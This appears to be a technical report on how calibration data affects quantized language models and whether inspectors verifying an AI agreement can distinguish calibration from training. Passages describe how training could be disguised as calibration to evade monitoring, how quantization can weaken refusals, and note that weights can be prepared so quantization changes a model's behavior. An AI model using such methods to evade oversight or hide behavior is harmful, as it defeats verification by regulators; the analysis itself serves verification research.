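| Method | Abstracts, calibrated on abstracts | Abstracts, calibrated on emails | Emails, calibrated on emails | Emails, calibrated on abstracts |
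|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 32.48 | 34.81 | 45.52 | 50.41 |
| AWQ | 32.56 | 33.16 | 44.57 | 45.07 |

When the calibration text was a different kind from the test text, GPTQ's perplexity rose by 2.3 points on the abstracts and 4.9 on the emails, while AWQ's rose by only about half a point on each. AWQ takes much less information from the sample, so it is less able to overfit. It also did better with 16 passages than GPTQ did with 192. However, Lin and colleagues made these comparisons on one model and did not report how much the results varied across repeated samples.

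Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, measured how much a compressed model's accuracy varies with the calibration set. They drew ten sets from each of five sources, including web pages, news articles and Wikipedia, and tested all 50 on nine models with 6.7 to 33 billion weights. Each set had 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, the usual amount for GPTQ. With GPTQ at 4 bits, the best and worst sets for a model differed by 0.9 to 1.6 points in average accuracy. The source of the text hardly mattered. On LLaMA-7B, the average accuracy for each source was between 63.1% and 63.3%, compared with 64.3% for the unquantized model. Accuracy across sets from the same source had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

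Williams and Aletras describe the effect of calibration data as substantial, but their most striking examples come from pruning, which removes weights. In one example, accuracy on a single test ranged from 52.7% to 61.7% depending on the calibration data.

Their perplexity results show a small benefit from matching the domain. On WikiText, quantized LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.85 after calibration on Wikipedia and 5.90 or 5.91 after calibration on the other sources, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 5.68 for the original model. Matched text therefore avoided about a quarter of the increase in perplexity, but the quantized model was still worse than the original. By contrast, quantization-aware training on WikiText-2 had lowered the perplexity of a LLaMA-7B copy far below the original's.

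Later models were less sensitive to the choice of calibration data. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, compared OPT-6.7B with five newer models, among them Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B. Calibrating 4-bit GPTQ on random punctuation marks instead of ordinary text made OPT much worse but left the newer models about as good. They also calibrated on up to 65,536 tokens in many languages and tested in English. OPT lost a lot of accuracy with most non-Latin alphabets, but the newer models did not.

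This is probably because large activations in newer models appear in much the same channels whatever the text. *DuQuant* (2024) also reports that the choice of calibration set had a minor effect on Llama-2-7B, and attributes the large activations more to the model's own layers than to the data.

Paglieri and colleagues also calibrated models on the complete test sets of ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and PIQA (physical common sense), including the answers, and then gave the quantized models the same tests. With GPTQ at 4 bits, no model scored significantly higher than it did when calibrated on ordinary text. Ordinary training on a test's answers would usually raise the score a great deal. But ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the experiment can't rule out a gain of a point or two.

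### Calibrating for a language

Calibration text is usually English, even for models that people use in other languages. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) tested calibration text in five single languages and three multilingual mixtures on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at 4 bits. It used about 262,000 tokens for AWQ and about a million for GPTQ, whatever the language.

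Most of the alternatives gave lower perplexity than English calibration, averaged over ten languages. The largest improvement was 3.52 points, for Llama with GPTQ. With AWQ, the same model improved only from 14.88 to 14.64. Under AWQ, each language generally benefited most from calibration in that language, and isiXhosa text also helped with the related languages Sotho and Zulu. These improvements are relative to English calibration, not to the unquantized model.

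Gains on tasks were less clear. On Global MMLU, a knowledge test in several languages, Llama quantized with GPTQ scored 48.9% after English calibration and 50.5% after calibration on a mixture of 112 languages. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could explain the difference.

Calibrating on Swahili text gave the best average score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (46.2%, against 45.5% for English) but the worst on Global MMLU (44.3%). The 4.6-point loss on Global MMLU is about three times the standard error of the difference. This pattern resembles overfitting, in that the same sample gave slightly better results on one task and much worse results on another. Chimoto and colleagues found that the activations from their Swahili sample covered a narrower range than those that occur when the model is in use, which may explain the loss.

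### Calibrating for particular tasks

The most thorough recent experiment is in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, November 2026). It used six models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B. It compared calibrating on generic text with calibrating on 208 documents, of which 128 were generic and 80 came from the training sets of the multiple-choice tests on which 2-bit quantization had done the most damage.

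The table gives average accuracy on ten tests, over four random draws of the calibration text. For each method, it shows results at the fewest bits at which the quantized models still worked reasonably well. SignRound V2 is a newer version of the gradient-based method behind AutoRound. AQLM stores groups of weights as sums of entries from learned codebooks. The six unquantized models averaged 64.3%.

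| Method | Bits | Generic text | Generic and task text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 3 | 60.53 | 60.49 | −0.04 |
| GPTQ | 3 | 57.47 | 57.70 | +0.23 |
| SignRound V2 | 2 | 53.67 | 55.50 | +1.83 (95% interval 0.91 to 2.75) |
| OmniQuant, five models | 2 | 42.25 | 44.03 | +1.78 (1.28 to 2.27) |
| AQLM | About 2 | 59.06 | 59.80 | +0.73 (−0.14 to 1.61) |

At 4 bits, using the task text changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for every method tested. At 2 bits, it helped SignRound V2 recover about 17% of the accuracy lost to quantization, but the quantized models still scored almost nine points below the originals on average.

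The effect of task text seems to depend at least as much on how much accuracy quantization has removed as on whether the method uses gradients. All three methods with a 2-bit row use gradients, but task text also helps GPTQ, which does not. On Llama-3.1-70B at 2 bits, it raised GPTQ's accuracy from 36.7% to 39.0%, a larger gain than the 0.9 points with SignRound V2. The original model scores 72.2%, so GPTQ starts from a much lower score.

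Jiang and colleagues also compared gains across tests, using SignRound V2 on five of the models. Scores rose by an average of 3.9 points on the three tests they had targeted, but by only 0.2 points (interval −0.8 to 1.2) on five tests whose training data were not in the mixture. Llama-2-7B gained 5.1 points on the targeted tests and lost 1.2 on the others, which suggests that some of its improvement came at the expense of other tasks.

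As a further control, Jiang and colleagues marked wrong answers as correct in the calibration documents. The gain fell only from 1.60 to 1.44 points, compared with a gain of 0.88 when they left the answers unmarked. A model that learned facts from the documents should have done worse with false ones. More likely, question-and-answer text produces activations similar to those in the tests, so the quantizer preserves the layers' behavior on that kind of input. Consistent with this, documents from other science tests raised MMLU scores by 1.5 points more than documents from MMLU's own training data did.

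The control isn't conclusive. The documents still listed every candidate answer, including the right one. Jiang and colleagues also found apparent matches between test questions and calibration files, and they have not measured how these affect the scores. They ran the wrong-answer test only with SignRound V2.

Other researchers have found that the choice of calibration data affects results at 4 bits. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) describes a way to pick 128 passages that together activate as many outlier channels as possible. This raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points with AWQ and 1.1 to 1.6 with GPTQ, compared with random passages. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models quantized with AWQ averaged 69.9% accuracy on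 ARC-Challenge when calibrated on WikiText and 71.5% when calibrated on a selected mixture, though the best choice varied from test to test.

These gains are about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 50 sets in the earlier GPTQ experiment. They were measured on individual tests, whereas Jiang and colleagues averaged ten, and averaging can hide a gain on one test. The selected passages recovered part of the performance lost to quantization but did not make the copies better than the original models.

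Multi-step reasoning often suffers more from quantization. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, tested seven models on mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 50.7% to 46.4% with 4-bit AWQ and 46.0% with 4-bit GPTQ. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 24.0% to 8.0% with AWQ and 7.2% with GPTQ.

Calibrating on reasoning text is an obvious remedy, but a narrow sample has risks in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, so some sub-networks may process very little of the sample. *GSQ* (2026) gives this as a reason the choice of text matters particularly for such models, and compares reasoning text alone with a wider mixture on a 2-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

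Li and colleagues recovered much of the lost mathematical ability another way, by fine-tuning the quantized models on as few as 332 chosen examples, which took three to five minutes on one chip. SmoothQuant uses more examples for calibration, 512 sentences, but the fine-tuning rewarded correct solutions, and that mattered more than the number of examples.

### Bias, refusals and other trained behavior

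*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) compares changing GPTQ's calibration text with changing its objective. Calibrating on sentences that contain stereotypes, instead of on web pages, changed accuracy and perplexity only slightly. Fair-GPTQ also adds a term to the objective that penalizes biased behavior. On a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the same calibration sentences for both methods, the added term raised accuracy on a test of biased answers from 32.0% to 43.5%. It also lowered the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype from 62.4% to 56.8%, where 50% would mean no preference.

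The term added in Fair-GPTQ optimizes for something other than matching the original model, so it would probably change the model even on a very fine quantization grid. By that test, Fair-GPTQ counts as learning and ordinary GPTQ does not, although both calibrate on the same sentences.

Refusals need their own tests because a model could lose some of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests while its average accuracy stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that calibration may preserve some capabilities and degrade others, so average accuracy isn't enough to establish safety. If a quantized copy refuses less often, quantization may have damaged its refusals, which round-to-nearest could do without any calibration text. Fewer refusals therefore don't show that the copy learned to comply from that text. Someone who controls the original weights can also prepare a model so that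 quantization changes its behavior.

### When the copy scores higher than the original

Quantized models sometimes score higher than their originals. Li and colleagues compared seven models with their 8-bit SmoothQuant versions on two mathematics tests. The quantized version scored higher in 6 of the 14 comparisons, by at most 0.45 points, or about six questions out of 1,319. This is roughly what chance would produce if quantization had almost no effect. Quantizing to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ did reduce accuracy, and those versions never beat the originals on either test.

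A single result can make a quantized model look better than the original. Lin and colleagues used AWQ to quantize CodeLlama-7B to 4 bits, and the quantized model solved 40.6% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 38.5% for the original. With ten attempts per problem, the quantized model did slightly worse, solving 49.3% compared with 49.8%.

In *LFQ* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.35% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while the original scored 70.79%, a difference of three prompts out of 541. The 4-bit model did worse than the original on mathematics and had higher perplexity.

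A difference in score can also exceed the noise without showing that the model gained an ability. Williams and Aletras tested SpQR, a method that keeps outlier weights at higher precision, on OPT-30B at 4 bits. The original model had a perplexity of 9.56 on WikiText, and the quantized copies averaged between 9.45 and 9.47, depending on the source of the calibration text. With ten calibration sets per source and standard deviations of about 0.05, variation between samples doesn't explain this improvement. But if the model had learned from the text, Wikipedia should have helped most with WikiText, and it gave the same result as web pages, so the content of the sample didn't cause the improvement. Evidence of learning from calibration text therefore needs a score that is better than the original's and depends on what the text contains.

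### Correcting overfitting with a penalty

Engineers who find that calibration overfits treat it as a defect. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the layer error for moving away from the original weights, so that the quantizer minimizes

‖WX − QX‖² + λ‖Q − W‖²

The first term is the usual layer error, and a larger λ keeps the weights closer to their original values. A refined version puts a larger penalty on changes to the weights that matter most.

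A small sample can mislead GPTQ in the earlier example of two weights of 0.6 on a grid of whole numbers. If their inputs have a true correlation of 0.1 but the sample gives 0.3, GPTQ rounds the first weight to 1 and moves the second to 0.48, which rounds to 0. On the sample, (1, 0) has an error of 0.376 and (1, 1) has an error of 0.416. On real inputs, (1, 0) is worse, with an error of 0.472 compared with 0.352 for (1, 1). If λ is a quarter of the total squared size of either input over the sample, GPTQ moves the second weight only to 0.504, which rounds to 1 and gives the lower error on real inputs.

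In GPTQ, this basic penalty has the same effect as raising the small constant added to the diagonal of XXᵀ, so the method has always included a weak form of it. Ridge regression uses the same technique to discourage large coefficients.

Zhao and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem. Suppose a layer has N possible quantized versions, all within a distance R of the original weights, and no input is longer than M. If the n calibration inputs are independent draws from the inputs the model will meet in use, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average error in use differs from the average error on the sample by at most

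R²M² √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Staying close to the original weights makes R smaller and tightens the limit, but the limit is still too loose to be a useful guarantee for a whole layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, one up-or-down choice per weight and the usual 262,144 tokens, it is more than four times the largest possible error, R²M². The theorem also assumes that the sample and later inputs come from the same source, so it doesn't cover a model calibrated on abstracts and used on emails.

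More calibration text reduces overfitting. In Williams and Aletras's experiments, GPTQ gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 6.13 with one passage and 5.90 with 128. One passage has 2,048 tokens, fewer than the 4,096 weights in a typical row of that model, while 128 passages provide 64 tokens for each weight in the row. Beyond that point, adding more text of the same kind helps little, and a mismatch between the calibration text and the model's later use matters more.

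The penalty gives the compression view some support because it discourages departures from the original weights. It isn't decisive, since developers sometimes use similar penalties in ordinary fine-tuning to preserve what a model has already learned. Defenders of the learning view can point out that overfitting, ridge regression and limits of this type all belong to the theory of learning from data, and that round-to-nearest needs none of them. The penalty makes almost no difference for an agreement based on compute or capability, because it adds very little computation and is meant to keep the copy closer to the original.

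### How much text the weights could hold

If a quantizer can round each of a model's 70 billion weights either up or down, its choices can hold one bit per weight, or 70 billion bits in total. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token of the calibration text takes at most 15 bits to record, so the usual sample fits in about 3.9 million bits. The rounding choices could therefore store almost 18,000 copies of the sample.

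The model can already predict much of the text, so there is less to store. At a perplexity of 10, a token carries about 3.3 bits of new information on average, so the sample contains roughly 110 kilobytes of it, which is still enough for thousands of facts.

Someone could hide the text in the weights by using the rounding of one weight in every 18,000 to record one bit. This would do negligible damage to the model, and a separate program could read the text back, but the model itself couldn't output it. So even if the weights have room for the text, a quantization procedure doesn't necessarily store it in a form the model can use.

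GPTQ rounds weights to reduce the layer error, which works against learning new facts. Suppose the sample includes the invented sentence "Ilse Morrant was born in Dunvale." After "born in", the original model gives Dunvale almost no probability. GPTQ tries to make each layer reproduce its original output on this sentence, so it tends to keep that probability low. Repeating the sentence in the sample strengthens this effect.

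This argument is strongest for inputs like those in the sample. On other inputs, the layer error constrains the quantized model much less, so the model can drift further from the original. There is no obvious reason for it to drift towards Dunvale. But the sentence does affect XXᵀ, and it is mathematically possible that a faint trace of it remains in the finished weights.

A developer could also add information to the model by selection. If she quantized it 1,000 times with different calibration samples and kept the copy that answered certain questions best, her choice would add at most about 10 bits of information about the right answers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is very little, but it would come from targets outside the original model.

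### A test with invented facts

The experiment with ARC-Challenge and PIQA came close to testing whether a model can acquire facts through calibration, but the original models could already answer many of the questions. Invented facts would avoid that problem. A researcher could make up 1,000 people, assign each to one of four invented towns and write five differently worded sentences about each person. At about 20 tokens per sentence, these would fill about 100,000 of the usual 262,144 tokens, and ordinary web text would fill the rest. No passage should mention the same person twice, because the original model could then predict the town by copying it from earlier in the passage.

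The researcher would prepare a second sample, identical except that each person was born in a different town. After quantizing one copy of the model with each sample, she would ask both copies where each person was born, using phrasing that appeared in neither sample. If the facts had entered the weights, each copy would favor the towns in its own sample. Damage from quantization could make both copies worse at answering, but it couldn't explain why each favored its own sample's towns.

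Guessing among four towns would be correct 25% of the time. With 1,000 people, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could detect accuracy of about 28% or more. Comparing the probabilities that the two copies assign to each town would reveal weaker traces. The researcher should repeat the experiment with several models and several random draws of the surrounding text. Each model should be tested at 4, 3 and 2 bits, because the calibration text had its largest effects at 2 bits.

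Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

| Version of the model | What it would show | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | Whether the names give the answers away | 25% |
| Round-to-nearest | Whether quantization changes the answers without any text | 25% |
| GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant | Whether calibration without a backward pass transfers facts | Probably close to 25% |
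| SignRound V2 | Whether calibration with gradients does | Probably close to 25% |
| Quantization-aware training that copies the original | Whether a full backward pass transfers facts when the original supplies the targets | Close to 25%, if the original doesn't know them |
| Quantization-aware training on the next token | Whether the test can detect learning at all | Well above 25% after enough passes over the text |

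The last control is essential. If next-token training on the same sentences also left recall at 25%, the sample would be too small or the questions too hard to show whether GPTQ stores the sentences' content in the model.

If next-token training succeeded and GPTQ stayed at 25%, the compression view would have much stronger evidence, at least for facts. If recall instead rose after GPTQ, and the towns recalled changed with the calibration sample, that would contradict the claim that calibration only chooses among errors. The size of the effect would matter for an agreement, because a copy that recalled 30% of the towns would have learned something, but much less efficiently than through ordinary training.

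The same design would work for refusals. Both samples would contain the same dangerous requests, followed by refusals in one and compliant answers in the other. If the two quantized copies refused equally often, any change from the original model's refusal rate would come from quantization and not from the example answers.

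## Can an inspector tell calibration from training?

The experiment with invented facts needs the original model, both calibration samples and both quantized copies. An inspector at a data center may have none of these and may have to judge a job by how long it runs, how much power it draws and how much data passes between the chips. Many calibration jobs would go uninspected under MIRI's draft, because Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, unmonitored. The single A100 that quantized OPT-175B has about a third of an H100's speed. Telling calibration from training becomes a problem in larger facilities, where a company might calibrate a model alongside other work, or train a model and declare it as calibration.

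### What each activity leaves to observe

Calibration and training both consist mainly of multiplying matrices, so an inspector can learn little about which one is running from a brief look at a chip's arithmetic. The two differ more in memory use, traffic between chips and how often the weights change.

During training, the software must keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer, or recompute them. It also holds a gradient for every weight and the optimizer's running averages. GPTQ holds one block of layers, that block's inputs and the matrix XXᵀ, which takes about 67 MB for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

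When many chips train one model on different batches of text, they must combine their gradients at every update. For 70 billion weights at two bytes per gradient, that is 140 GB of gradients per update. GPTQ can run on one chip. If several chips split the calibration sample, each could compute its part of XXᵀ and send it once per layer.

| Sign | GPTQ | Quantization-aware training |
|---|---|---|
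| Computation | Forward passes, XXᵀ and one pass over the columns | Forward and backward passes, repeated many times |
| Optimizer state | None | Up to 560 GB for 70 billion weights with AdamW |
| Versions of the weights | One quantized file | One per update; 40,000 in ParetoQ at 4 bits |
| Running time | 4.2 hours on one A100 for 175 billion weights | 41 hours on one A100 for 70 billion weights with EfficientQAT; far longer on billions of tokens |
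| Traffic between chips | Little or none | All the gradients at every update, if the chips split the data |

Weight changes are harder to count than the table suggests. GPTQ produces one file, but it first adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded many times. In a layer with 4,096 columns, the last column changes about 160 times in the chip's memory: once after each of the 31 earlier batches, once for each of the 127 columns before it in its own batch, and once when GPTQ rounds it. An inspector would do better to count finished versions of the model than changes in memory.

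### How feasible the monitoring is

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review ways for governments to check each other's compliance. They rate how feasible each mechanism is and estimate how long it would take to develop, assuming that a well-resourced government is trying to get around the rules. They focus mainly on large training runs, so applying their ratings to calibration is an inference.

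| What inspectors would monitor or restrict | Feasibility | Development time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to weights in memory | Medium | Under 3 years | No clear way to do it, and unknown reliability |
| Numerical precision | Low | Under 1 year | Developers also train at low precision |
| Backward passes, by blocking them | Low | 2 to 15 years | May be impossible, because the arithmetic resembles other operations |
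| Power draw | Medium | Under 1 year | Uncertain link to what the chips are doing |
| Power draw and network traffic, compared with approved jobs | High | Under 2 years | Inspectors need temporary access to code |
| Bandwidth between groups of chips, by limiting it | High | Under 1 year | Better methods of distributed training could defeat it |

Monitoring changes to the weights comes closest to what an inspector of calibration would want, but Scher and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone would implement it. They also describe a related mechanism, in which each chip regularly records a hash of its memory, a short code that changes if any weight changes. A series of hashes could show that a model changed once rather than thousands of times, but not whether that change came from GPTQ, round-to-nearest or someone loading a different model.

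An inspector can't reliably tell calibration from training by numerical precision, even though quantization reduces it. GPTQ calculates with the original 16-bit weights, and quantization-aware training also keeps full-precision weights until the end. Low precision doesn't rule out training either, because developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats.

Power draw could also mislead an inspector by making calibration look more like training than like ordinary use. When a model answers a prompt, it first processes all the prompt's tokens together, which draws a lot of power, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which draws less. Calibration processes text but generates none, so it should draw power steadily at the higher level. To help tell calibration from training, an inspector could measure the power draw of an approved calibration job while reading its code, then check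 whether later jobs declared as calibration show the same pattern. Calibration suits this method because the software runs the same steps each time.

Limits on bandwidth would make it less important to tell calibration from training. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group could calibrate models and serve users, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in one large training run. But it could still train on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which their draft requires approval, so a group of 128 would need less than a day.

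Scher and Thiergart judge that a government could disguise many outward signs of training while slowing it only modestly. They also doubt that mechanisms designed today would withstand attempts by superintelligent AI systems to evade them. In the nearer term, they argue, greater access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can read the code, for example, can check it for a backward pass directly instead of inferring one from power measurements.

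### Classifying jobs at cloud providers

An earlier study, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), considers whether cloud companies could classify their customers' jobs for a regulator. It divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Enhancement means refining a trained model with a smaller data set. That could describe calibration, but a company that calibrates a model is usually preparing to deploy it.

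According to Heim and colleagues, the signs of a frontier training run in 2024 would include tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, regular communication patterns and little contact with the internet. In six interviews, cloud companies said they often collect these kinds of measurements already. Providers should be able to distinguish a four-hour job on one chip from such a run. Calibration is harder to distinguish from a small fine-tuning job, because both may occupy one chip for a few hours.

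Researchers have built classifiers that distinguish AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. Separating calibration from training is a different task. The researchers also ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data center.

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if alarms go to a regulator. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training, and a classifier misclassifies about 5% of jobs of either kind. It would catch nine or ten of the undeclared jobs but also raise about 500 false alarms.

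Compute accounting avoids this problem because it measures how much computation a customer used, regardless of its purpose. Cloud companies already record the type of chip and the hours of use for billing. Multiplying the hours by the chips' top speed gives an upper limit on the size of any job they ran. An inspector who can't recognize GPTQ can still conclude that four hours on one A100 is too little for a large training run, though several small jobs could be parts of a larger one.

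### Weights that change with every prompt

Even a reliable monitor of weight changes would have trouble with test-time quantization, which recalculates the quantized weights from the user's own input. Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang (2026), in *TTQ*, describe a fast version of AWQ that needs no calibration sample in advance. When a prompt arrives, the software gives each input channel of a layer the scale

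s_i = (‖X_i‖² + λ)^(α/2)

where ‖X_i‖² is the sum of the squares of channel i's values over the prompt, and λ is a constant. The software then scales and rounds the weights much as AWQ does, but it keeps α and λ fixed to save time. The computer also has to keep the original weights, because each new prompt starts from them.

The extra work, as a share of the layer's ordinary computation, is roughly

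1/d′ + 3/T

for a layer with d′ outputs and a prompt of T tokens. With 4,096 outputs and 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.3%. With only 10 tokens it would be about 30%, so the method suits long prompts better.

Koike-Akino and colleagues tested test-time quantization on Qwen3-1.7B at 3 bits, averaging perplexity over three collections of text. The original model had a perplexity of 24.2, and round-to-nearest raised it to 162.8. AWQ gave between 28.2 and 30.0, depending on the calibration text, and test-time quantization gave 27.3. Adding a small unquantized correction to each layer lowered this to 26.4, but AWQ had no such correction, so 27.3 is the fairer comparison. On OPT-6.7B, test-time quantization had no advantage over AWQ. Both gave about 13.6, compared with 13.1 for the original model.

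If a service handled a million prompts a day this way, one at a time, its quantized weights would go through 25 times as many changes in a day as in an entire 4-bit ParetoQ run. But the changes would not accumulate, because the original weights would stay the same. A given prompt would produce the same quantized weights the next day. Inspectors could therefore check a hash of the original weights and ignore the temporary quantized copies.

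The wording of the rule would still matter. Read literally, SB 1047's phrase about exposing a model to additional data could cover every prompt. MIRI's definition of a training run probably would not cover calibration that sets the scales with a fixed formula, because it involves no search.

### Quantization as a step in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, repeated quantization can be part of real training. The model has to generate new answers before every update, which can take most of the training time. *Jet-RL* (2026) reports that, for a model with 8 billion weights, generation took more than 70% of training time once answers could be longer than about 8,000 tokens. Developers can shorten this stage by using a quantized copy of the model to generate the answers.

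*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at NVIDIA. After every update, the software takes the new 16-bit weights, rounds them to an 8-bit floating-point format and loads them into the program that writes the next answers. This rounding uses only the weights, but the system can also store the model's cache in 8 bits. The scales for the cache depend on activations, so the software recalibrates them at every step. In one version, this calibration runs inside the training loop and uses training data, namely a sample of the training prompts and the model's own answers.

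Quantizing the weights and activations made text generation 10–20% faster for a model with 8 billion weights and 30–50% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. With the cache quantized too, the smaller model generated text up to 44% faster. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports a similar system for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, where 8-bit copies cut generation time by 30% and total training time by nearly 20%.

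In these systems, the copy that generates the answers differs slightly from the model being trained on them, a problem *AIS* (2026) also tries to correct. Qiu and colleagues correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to a maximum of 2. If the 16-bit model gives a token a probability of 60% and the copy gives it 50%, the token counts 1.2 times. Without this correction, the smaller model's accuracy fell noticeably. In one experiment on the larger model, training collapsed at around step 700 even with the correction. Training in 8 bits as well kept the two versions closer together and avoided the collapse, which is another reason not to treat low precision as a sign of inference.

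If one set of chips alternated between generating answers and updating the weights, an inspector who checked at random would usually find an existing model generating text. Some systems put the two stages on separate chips, so the chips that generate answers never run a backward pass. The sign of training is that these chips receive a complete new set of weights at every step, about 30 GB for 30 billion weights at 8 bits. In test-time quantization, nothing comparable arrives from outside.

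MIRI's draft classifies reinforcement learning as training, so the legal answer is clear once an inspector has seen the whole system. An exemption for quantization should not cover any quantized copy whose answers developers use to train the original model.

### What each rule would require

Inspectors would face different tasks under a rule against any weight change, a rule against backward passes and a limit on declared compute.

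| Rule | What inspectors would have to see | Likely false alarms | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the weights | The weights, or frequent hashes of them | Round-to-nearest, all calibration, test-time quantization at every prompt, and loading another approved model | Little, if the monitoring worked |
| No backward pass | The code, or the operations on every chip | GuidedQuant, SpinQuant and block-by-block methods such as AutoRound; research that computes gradients but leaves the weights alone | Learning without gradients |
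| No undeclared compute above a limit | The number of chips and hours, plus the code and data of large jobs | Long inference jobs, until the operator shows what they were | Small training jobs, such as instruction training with EfficientQAT |

The compute rule fits existing records best, and ordinary calibration would not trigger it. For larger runs, MIRI's draft requires the operator to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Under the draft, the total is the higher of the actual operation count and its 16-bit equivalent, so an operator can't lower it by using 8-bit arithmetic.

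Measured and declared totals may still differ for innocent reasons. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run is declared at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the software recomputes activations to save memory. An inspector who treated every such gap as hidden training would raise false alarms.

If a declared calibration job looks suspicious, inspectors could repeat it. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running short segments of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust, and rate this as moderately feasible within one to five years. GPTQ takes little enough compute to repeat in full. The operator would hand over the original weights, the calibration sample and the settings, and the inspectors would run GPTQ and compare the resulting file with the one in use. A close match would be strong evidence that the operator had done nothing else to the weights.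 The comparison would need a small tolerance because tiny arithmetic differences between chips can shift a weight to the neighboring grid value.

Inspectors could do this now for a model with published weights. If the weights are secret, they would need a facility that both governments trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart expect such a facility to take one to six years to develop.
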